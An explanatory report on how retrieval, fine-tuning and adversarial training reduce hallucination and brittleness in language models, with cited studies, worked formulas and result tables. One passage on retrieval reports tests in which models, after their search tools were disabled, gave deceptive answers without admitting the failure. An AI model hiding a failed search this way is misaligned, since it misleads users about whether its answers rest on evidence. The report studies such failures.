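# Retrieval, fine-tuning and adversarial training as remedies for AI hallucination and brittleness

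## What goes wrong, and what each remedy changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state falsehoods in the same confident tone as truths, which researchers call hallucination. They also sometimes fail on an input that barely differs from one they handle well. This is called brittleness, and it also affects other machine-learning systems, such as those that recognise images. Developers rely mainly on three remedies: giving the model documents to answer from, training it further to be factual or decline to answer, and training it on the kinds of input that make it fail.

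### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-paragraph answer takes a hundred or more repetitions of this process, and no step in it checks whether a statement is true.

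The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a general-audience summary of a research paper with the same title, points out that the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

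Suppose a model is completing the text "She was born on". Millions of training passages contain dates, so the model will almost certainly produce a well-formed one. But this woman's birth date may have appeared in the training text once or never, and the sentence reads equally smoothly either way. OpenAI contrasts arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday, which follow no pattern, with spelling and brackets, which are consistent enough that errors in them disappear as models grow. This lack of a pattern is also the basis of the argument that some hallucination is a statistical necessity.

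The fluency of a model's text is not evidence that the text is true. In human writing, fluency is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who can write a precise paragraph about a statute has probably read it. Readers may well judge machine text the same way and be misled.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or lacks support in the sources supplied to the model. A hallucination that conflicts with the world is a factual error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

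The other kind is the unsupported claim, which the supplied document does not back. Suppose a firm asks for a summary of a lease, and the summary says the tenant may leave on sixty days' notice. This sounds plausible because many leases have such a clause, but this lease does not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes much the same distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations.

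The term "hallucination" has no settled definition, and an answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a model whose input says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, counts any credible-looking output as a hallucination if it is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context.

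An unsupported claim can also be true. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. (The three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.) They included 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents and asked each three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted all 33 as successes. But they are a warning to a customer who bought the system to answer from its own files, because the product was drawing on the model's memory, meaning what the model can recall from its trained weights without documents. That memory does not contain the correct answer to a question about a private contract or a patient's notes, so the same behaviour produces an invented one.

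### Brittleness

Brittleness is failure on inputs that differ slightly, or in an unforeseen way, from inputs the system handles well. For example, a model asked whether two pounds of feathers or one pound of lead is heavier may reply that they weigh the same, which is the answer to the familiar riddle about a pound of each. Similarly, a model shown a photograph of a neon sign with letters in several colours may list the colour of every vowel correctly but fail when asked about the third letter of each word.

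The neon sign example comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 18 current models. The test has 136 families of four tasks. Tasks in a family share the same logic and difficulty but differ in names, order or layout, and at least three of four people solved each family's original version. The researchers ran every task six times per model, then estimated how often a model would get all four versions in a family right on four tries each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and fully consistent on an estimated 92.4% of families. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

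Part of that drop occurs because sixteen tries give a model sixteen chances to slip, but chance slips do not explain everything. In one task family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong on 78 of 108 tries and the other three versions wrong on only 11 of 324, so they had the general ability to do the task. Kelly and colleagues also traced 8% of wrong answers to the feathers-and-lead pattern, in which a model solves the well-known puzzle or accepts a false premise and misses the changed detail. Their percentages do not describe everyday use, because they kept only tasks that at least one model in a trial panel had already failed.

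Hallucination and brittleness overlap. The answer "They weigh the same" is a confident falsehood, so it counts as both. Hallucination describes a single output, while brittleness describes how performance changes from one input to the next.

A system can receive unfamiliar inputs by accident or by design. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a system's training and those it receives in use, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 and asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami because the right answer has changed since its training. Shift can also occur when the right answers stay the same but the system receives phrasing or images that were rare in its training.

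An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, often without making it look unusual to a person. A model that fails on one input in a million will seldom fail by accident, but an attacker needs only that one input and can keep searching until he finds it. Error rates on ordinary inputs are therefore a poor measure of safety under attack. The Google DeepMind test falls somewhere between ordinary use and an attack, because researchers searched for failures among questions that a user might innocently ask.

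### Calibration, abstention and coverage

This report uses three terms to describe a model's errors. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts. Calibration is how closely the model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance.

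In this invented example, two models take the same 100-question test and attach 90% confidence to every answer they give.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (coverage) | 95 | 60 |
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| "I don't know" (abstention) | 5 | 40 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 63% | 92% |
| Confidence stated with each answer | 90% | 90% |

Model A gives 60 right answers to Model B's 55, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks A first, even though A is wrong seven times as often. Model B is close to calibrated, since its stated confidence of 90% nearly matches its 92% accuracy on the questions it answers. Model A's stated confidence is 27 points higher than its accuracy.

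Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Model A scores 60 − 35*k* and Model B scores 55 − 5*k*, so B scores higher when *k* exceeds one sixth. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. With no penalty, it should always guess, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined have no penalty for wrong answers.

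As in the invented table, a real model can give more right answers than another and also more wrong ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI reported in 2025 that on this test its older model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. Almost all of the difference was in how often they abstained, which was 1% for o4-mini and 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Document-based products from 2026 make far fewer errors but show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues, Google's product was right on 96.8% of questions and OpenAI's on 94.8%, yet by the same figures Google's was wrong on about 3.0% and OpenAI's on about 1.9%.

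Abstention also has a drawback, since a model that declines every question never errs but is useless. An error rate therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Calibration isn't enough either. If Model A gave 63% confidence to each of its 95 answers, it would be well calibrated, but a user couldn't tell which 35 were wrong. To abstain well, a model needs to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

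### Where the remedies act

Return to the lease, and suppose a lawyer asks what notice the tenant must give.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model receives their text along with the question. Do Rosario and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without retrieval, and found that retrieval raised its share of correct answers from 28.6% to 94.8%. The test favored retrieval because they had collected one document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer.

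Fine-tuning changes how the model answers. Developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. If a lease has no notice clause, for example, they might reward the model for saying so instead of supplying a typical one. The new behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so it carries over to every later question, whether or not the question comes with a document.

Adversarial training also changes the weights, but it aims to improve how the model responds to hard inputs. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure that alternates between finding the change to an input, within set limits, that most increases the model's error and adjusting the weights so that the model gets the changed input right. For the lease, a hard input might be a question that assumes a notice period, or a page with a misleading sentence inserted.

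A check outside the model works on the finished answer and changes neither the input nor the weights. When an answer quotes a clause from a lease, for example, a simple program could search the lease for those words and hold the answer back if they are missing.

Each of these remedies has advocates who would rely mainly on it to make models reliable. Advocates of retrieval argue that models go wrong mostly when they must recall what they could have read. Those who favor fine-tuning argue that a model can learn to state what it knows and decline to answer when it doesn't know. Supporters of adversarial training argue that a system becomes dependable by training it, before release, on the inputs that would break it. Those who favor outside checks argue that no training makes a model trustworthy enough on its own, so something else has to catch its errors.

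They differ on whether a lower error rate is enough or critical use needs a bound. Yang and colleagues think an upper limit on the error rate that holds with high probability may be important in medicine, law and finance. Model B's five errors in 100 are a rate measured on a test. Turning that rate into a guarantee, meaning a bound on failure that holds under stated assumptions, requires an assumption about future questions. If they are random draws from the same source as the test, we can say with 95% confidence that B will get fewer than 11% of them wrong. The assumption fails under distribution shift, or when someone picks questions to make the model fail.

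## The case for retrieval: give the model documents to answer from

Advocates of retrieval argue that a model doesn't need to remember what it can look up. Similarly, a careful lawyer who is asked about a notice period opens the lease instead of trusting her memory.

No model can memorise more than a small part of all the facts there are, and some facts change after training ends, as Lionel Messi's club did. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses a newer transfer as a test case, the footballer Bernardo Silva's 2026 move from Manchester City to Real Madrid. Correcting a model's weights takes more training, while anyone can replace a document in minutes. The system can also show the passage it used, so the reader can check it.

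Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) made much the same argument in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. They complained that a model's memory was hard to revise and gave little insight into why the model answered as it did. A store of ordinary text has neither problem, since people can read and edit it.

### From a question to a cited answer

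Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Much of the work happens before the question arrives.

Software first splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut every article in the December 2018 Wikipedia into 100-word pieces, which gave them 21 million passages. Splitting helps because an article about a footballer may cover his childhood and his transfers, while only a sentence or two answers the question. But a passage that begins "He joined the club in July" is useless if the split left the player's name in the previous passage.

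An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train embedding models on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that the two get similar vectors even when they share few words. The vector for the question about Silva should be closer to the one for "He is a midfielder for Real Madrid" than to the one for the passage about the dog.

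When a question comes in, the system also turns it into a vector and looks for the passages with the nearest vectors. Lewis and colleagues measured nearness by the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Doing this for 21 million passages would be slow, so they used an index that examines only a small part of the collection but occasionally misses the best match. They also tried plain keyword search, which got 31.8% of ordinary questions right, against 44.0% for vector search, but was slightly better for checking claims about named people and things. Many systems now run both searches and merge the results.

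The next step is reranking. The embedding model computed each passage's vector without using the question, whereas a reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the system reranks a shortlist of perhaps fifty and keeps the best few. For Silva, the shortlist might include a current encyclopedia entry, a 2025 report of a match he played for Manchester City and a profile of his early career. A good reranker puts the encyclopedia entry first. Reranking is optional, and Lewis and colleagues did not use it.

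The software then pastes the remaining passages into the prompt with the question. It usually numbers them and instructs the model to answer only from them, cite them by number, and say so if they don't contain the answer. The model still generates its answer one token at a time, but with the encyclopedia entry in its input, "Real Madrid" is a much more probable continuation than it was from memory alone.

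In many systems the model also writes the citation, and the software only turns it into a link. The model predicts the citation as it does the rest of the text. The cited passage is therefore not guaranteed to support the sentence, and someone has to open the link to check.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole process as one probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

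Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a passage. The sum covers the passages the search ranked highest, typically five or ten. The factor *p*(*z* | *x*) is the weight the retriever gives a passage for this question. It grows exponentially with the inner product of the question and passage vectors, so a slightly higher inner product gives a much larger weight. The factor *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the language model produces the answer given the question and that one passage.

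Here are some invented numbers for the question about Silva.

| Passage | Weight of the passage | Chance of "Real Madrid" given the passage | Chance of "Manchester City" given the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current encyclopedia entry | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Match report from 2025 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Profile of his early career | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The probability of "Real Madrid" is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10, or about 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.38 for "Manchester City". If the retriever had given the match report a weight of 0.60 and the encyclopedia entry 0.30, the wrong club would have been more likely, by 0.65 to 0.33, with no change to the language model. The profile doesn't include his present club, so with that passage the model relies on its memory, which is out of date.

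The formula also shows how Lewis and colleagues could train the retriever without labelling the right passages. They adjusted the system to make known correct answers more probable. Giving more weight to passages that make the correct answer likely increases the sum, so the retriever learned from the answers alone to find useful passages. This training raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 41.2% to 44.0%.

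Most current systems now put all the chosen passages into one prompt and generate one answer, instead of computing the sum. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes this approach. The retriever's weights then matter only for choosing the passages. If the retriever chooses both the encyclopedia entry and the match report, the language model has to determine which one to rely on.

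### What the 2020 experiments found

Lewis and colleagues built a system that gave a language model with 400 million parameters (weights) access to Wikipedia. It scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory. The much smaller model's higher score supports the claim about memorising.

They also asked people to compare the factual accuracy of clues that models wrote for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* when given the answers. The evaluators saw 452 pairs of clues, one from the retrieval system and one from BART, the same language model without retrieval. They judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They judged both good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority in the rest. Retrieval clearly did better, though BART is tiny by today's standards, and the pairs in which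 both clues were poor show that plenty of errors remained.

Another experiment tested whether new documents could update the system without any training. The researchers listed 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With the 2018 Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When it had the 2016 Wikipedia but was asked about the 2018 leaders, it named 4% correctly. The answers followed the documents, as advocates of retrieval want, but this also means the answers become outdated if nobody updates the documents.

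The model could still answer some questions from memory. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions query, the system was right 11.8% of the time. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over older systems that could only copy text from a passage. But answering from memory is a fault in a product meant to answer only from a customer's files.

### Letting the model run the search

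The original design searches once, before the model writes anything, and uses whatever comes back. Mishra and colleagues point out that this system retrieves even when it doesn't need to, can't recover from a bad search, and struggles when it needs one fact to find another. For example, if the question is who coaches Silva's club, a single search can miss the page that names the coach, because that page may not mention Silva.

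Two earlier methods tackled parts of this. Self-RAG, published by Akari Asai and colleagues in 2023, trained a model to produce special markers as it wrote. These indicated whether it needed to search, whether a passage was relevant and whether the passage supported what it had just written. Corrective RAG, published by Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues in 2024, added a small separate model that graded the retrieved passages. If the grades were poor, the system discarded the passages and searched the web instead.

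Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, combine several of these ideas. Their system first answers from memory and scores its own confidence. If the score is too low, it searches trusted sources on the subject, grades what it finds and moves on to the open web if nothing passes. It then writes a new answer, breaks it into single claims and scores how well the passages support them. If support is too weak and no source remains, it apologises and declines to answer. On questions about who held a post at a given time, a judge model preferred this system's answers to those of a small model working from memory 83.7% of the time. The system still tended to answer questions built on a false premise, and Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question has an answer before searching.

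Since about 2025, the model itself has made most of these decisions in leading chatbots. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, define agentic search as reasoning interleaved with repeated retrieval. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches its search limit. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop around a working memory that starts with just the user's question. At each step the model chooses to search, reason, use another tool or stop, and the software adds the result to the memory. For the question about the coach, the model can look up Silva's club, find that it is Real Madrid, and then search for Real Madrid's coach.

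In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the old advice against using chatbots as search engines no longer held. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, he described a model that often did an unreasonable amount of work to find an answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was less persistent. When Walters and colleagues tested it, it searched every time it could but averaged only 1.58 searches per task.

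### How much retrieval helps

The cleanest evidence comes from testing the same model on the same kind of question with and without search. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports gpt-5-thinking's score without the web, and *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports its score with search. Walters and colleagues asked about facts that had changed after the models' training, such as Silva's club. Hu and colleagues gave 13 models harder questions, many requiring several steps, about fast-changing subjects.

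| Questions | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 95.1% |
| Facts changed since training | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| Harder, fast-changing subjects | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Harder, fast-changing subjects | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Harder, fast-changing subjects | Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Fan and colleagues point out that roughly 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so the model's score of 95.1% with web access leaves little room for improvement. Without the web, the same model was wrong on 40% of questions. But SimpleQA's questions have short answers that should not change over time, and such answers are easy to look up. The test therefore supports the argument that there are too many facts to memorise, but provides little evidence about facts that change.

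Walters and colleagues fill that gap. Their percentages exclude abstentions and are based on 103 answers without search and 201 with it, so search seems to have raised coverage as well as accuracy. They also gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same search results for each fact. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored highest, at 95.4%, while Luna scored 91.8%, so a large memory evidently mattered little here. The setup favored retrieval because the researchers added the right page to the results whenever the search engine had missed it.

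The results from Hu and colleagues are less favorable to retrieval. Part of their test consists of questions that their creators had refined until leading models consistently failed, so low scores are expected. The uneven gains from search are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 30.6 points and Gemma 4 only 2.1. GPT-5.4 also did much worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's built-in one. The benefit of retrieval thus depends on the quality of the search and on how well the model can use the results.

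Real questions often call for longer answers, which OpenAI tested with browsing switched on. It took prompts from two public tests: LongFact, which asks for detailed explanations of objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. It then used its o3 model to list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web. OpenAI found errors in at most 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on each set of prompts, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% of o3's.

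OpenAI also tested the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing. It found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's, and that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. The newer model averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7, so it did not avoid errors simply by saying much less. Another model with web access graded the claims, and people who checked its work agreed with it on only 75% of claims, so the exact rates are uncertain.

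These long-form figures, which advocates of retrieval sometimes cite, are weaker evidence than they look. Both models could browse, so browsing alone can't explain the gap between them. Fan and colleagues add that the GPT-5 family can reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact even without browsing, and that such tests favor subjects the web covers extensively. The figures do show how low the error rate of a complete system with browsing can be on familiar subjects.

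*GPT-5.6* (2026), a later OpenAI publication, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had reported mistakes. These results compare models and don't isolate the effect of search, so the tests by Walters and Hu and their colleagues remain better evidence on retrieval.

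### What advocates of retrieval promise

Careful advocates of retrieval say that it reduces errors and makes those that remain easier for readers to check. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their system hallucinated "less", and warned that Wikipedia or any other source would probably never be entirely factual. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar of 39 researchers, describes retrieval as an effective way to ground a model's statements in documents. But one of the seminar's working groups listed the search, the model's reasoning and the quality of the data as separate sources of uncertainty, and called for better ways to detect that uncertainty and tell users about it.

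Some evidence suggests that checking citations works. Walters and colleagues examined citations in answers to questions that asked for sources. When the answer was out of date, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted it, so a reader who opened the link could have caught the mistake. When the answer was current, only 6 of 694 did. Checking fails when the source is wrong too. Five months after Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive, Luna's answer still named Alex Chriss and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website, which would have made a reader who followed the link more confident in the error.

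Retrieval is likely to reduce errors mainly on questions that have an answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search generally made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. One possible reason is that a search nearly always returns something, and a model can build a plausible reply from a page on roughly the right subject.

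Retrieval also requires the model to admit when a search has failed. OpenAI tested this by disabling tools such as web browsing or making them return errors. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fails to mention a missing search tool about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol does. This improvement came from changes to the models, so retrieval still depends partly on training.

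Some vendors, notably of legal research tools, went further than the researchers and promised no hallucinations at all. Retrieval cannot guarantee that, because the search may return the wrong passage, and even the right passage only makes a correct answer more likely. Fan and colleagues found that even the best system with web search hallucinated about 30% of its claims on a test of long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding.

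## The case for fine-tuning: train the model to state what it knows and decline the rest

Retrieval still depends on how the model behaves when the search fails or the question has no answer. Advocates of fine-tuning argue that further training can improve this behaviour. They point out that a model's outputs already contain signs of how likely it is to be right. Ordinary training gives the model little reason to act on those signs and often rewards guessing, so changing the reward should change how the model behaves.

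### Signs of uncertainty

One sign that a model knows a fact is that it gives the same answer every time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man in three attempts, whereas large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. A tester can check for consistency without knowing the right answer or examining the model's weights.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each factual question from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and kept the most common one. With more samples, the share of wrong answers fell, while the shares of right answers and abstentions rose. The model needed no extra training for this.

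The probabilities inside a model are another sign. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. They add that models may lose this calibration in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that makes the model's highly rewarded answers more likely.

Neither sign is foolproof. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, a model may give the same wrong answer twenty times out of twenty.

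### A scoring rule that makes guessing unprofitable

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval doesn't change this, because guessing is still the best response when the search fails. They propose choosing how confident a model should be before it answers, then calculating the penalty for a wrong answer from that threshold.

If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of *k*/(*k* + 1). Setting that threshold to a required confidence *t* gives a penalty of *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

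Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold and the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model beats a cautious one only when the penalty turns out to be low. If the penalty is stated, one model could do best at every threshold by adjusting which questions it answers. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have worked similarly.

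The proposal would also add thresholds to the tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which scores software repairs. A separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Although the proposal concerns tests, developers can use the same scoring to set rewards in training.

### Factuality preference tuning

A long answer, such as a biography, is harder to score because it may contain fifteen true claims and ten false ones. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to score such answers automatically and train a model on the scores.

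Take the prompt "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma". The procedure starts by sampling ten biographies from the model, with enough randomness that they differ. Another model, GPT-3.5, then splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" or "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute". (He was born in 1955 and plays the cello.)

The researchers then tried two ways of scoring the claims. In the first, a small model checks each claim against the Wikipedia article, and the biography's score is the share of claims that the article supports. In the second, which uses no reference text, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a small language model answers it 20 times. If 14 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.7. This score measures how consistent the answers are without checking that they match the claim, so it mainly favours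 biographies that stick to subjects the model is sure about.

The software then compares each pair of biographies of the same person and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred and the other as rejected. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties.

The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

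*L* = −E[ log σ( β log( π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) ) − β log( π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) ) ) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs.

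At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The number inside σ rises to 0.69, σ to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to where it started. This limits its drift towards answers that exploit quirks in the scoring.

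After training, the model writes its answers without splitting them into claims or looking anything up. Tian and colleagues tested the method on answers about people and medical conditions that were not in the training set. These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama-1 7B.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: right | Medical answers: wrong |
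|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Preference tuning, scored against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Preference tuning, scored by consistency | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

Scoring against Wikipedia removed more than two-thirds of the false claims from the biographies without reducing the number of true ones. Human checkers also found that accuracy rose, from 58% to 85%, so the improvement was not limited to the automatic scores.

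The consistency-scoring results test more directly whether models carry useful signs of uncertainty. The biography results clearly show that they do, but on medical questions Llama-1's share of correct claims barely rose, from 63.0% to 64.2%. Llama-2 improved more on medicine, from 63.5% to 70.4%, but its consistency scores came from Llama-1, so that gain doesn't show that Llama-2 could detect its own errors.

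### Keeping the model helpful

Tian and colleagues trained for one kind of task at a time, but a general assistant also has to write stories and give advice. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training for helpfulness can work against factuality, because the usual reward favours long, detailed answers, and more detail brings more errors. After ordinary preference training, biographies by Llama-2 70B went from 21.1 right and 26.8 wrong claims to 24.6 right and 35.0 wrong. Training on factuality alone reduced the wrong claims to 23.9, but an automatic judge of helpfulness preferred the resulting answers to the ordinary model's only 40.8% of the time.

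FLAME combines the two aims. The model first classifies each instruction as factual, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, or non-factual, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead of human-written ones, because training on facts that are new to a model can increase hallucination. They then ran DPO on preference pairs, some chosen for helpfulness and others for factuality.

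The final FLAME model made fewer errors than the ordinary model without being less helpful, winning 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons between the two. Its biographies still contained more wrong claims than right ones, averaging 28.5 wrong and 25.9 right. Some of the improvement came from saying less about obscure subjects. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

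Researchers still use this method. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries, which extends the method from factual errors to unsupported claims.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so training can target the reasoning as well as the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, checked each step of a model's reasoning against web search results and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to drop or soften anything that rested on unreliable steps. The researchers trained models on both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, so that a model learns to label its own steps and leave out the doubtful ones without searching the web.

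On five tests of long answers, this raised the average score of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from 67.5 to 73.1. The score combines the share of claims that are correct with whether the answer contains enough of them. Reinforcement learning with fact-checking rewards reached 69.2 at best. Training the model to decline whole questions lowered the score to 44.2, because one doubtful claim could make it withhold an otherwise useful answer. For long answers, leaving out a doubtful sentence seems to work much better than refusing to reply.

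### Training a model to decline

Declining the whole question makes more sense when the answer is a single fact. Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning, an early method for this, in 2024. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which they asked the model each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

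R-Tuning sets these labels once, before training starts, but what the model can answer may change during training. TruthRL instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model generates a group of responses to each question. TruthRL subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

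Suppose a group of four contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the other three answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the abstention gets −1.73. Training therefore encourages "I don't know" on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. A reward that gives wrong answers and abstentions the same value can't do this.

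These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reward that treats wrong answers and abstentions alike | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
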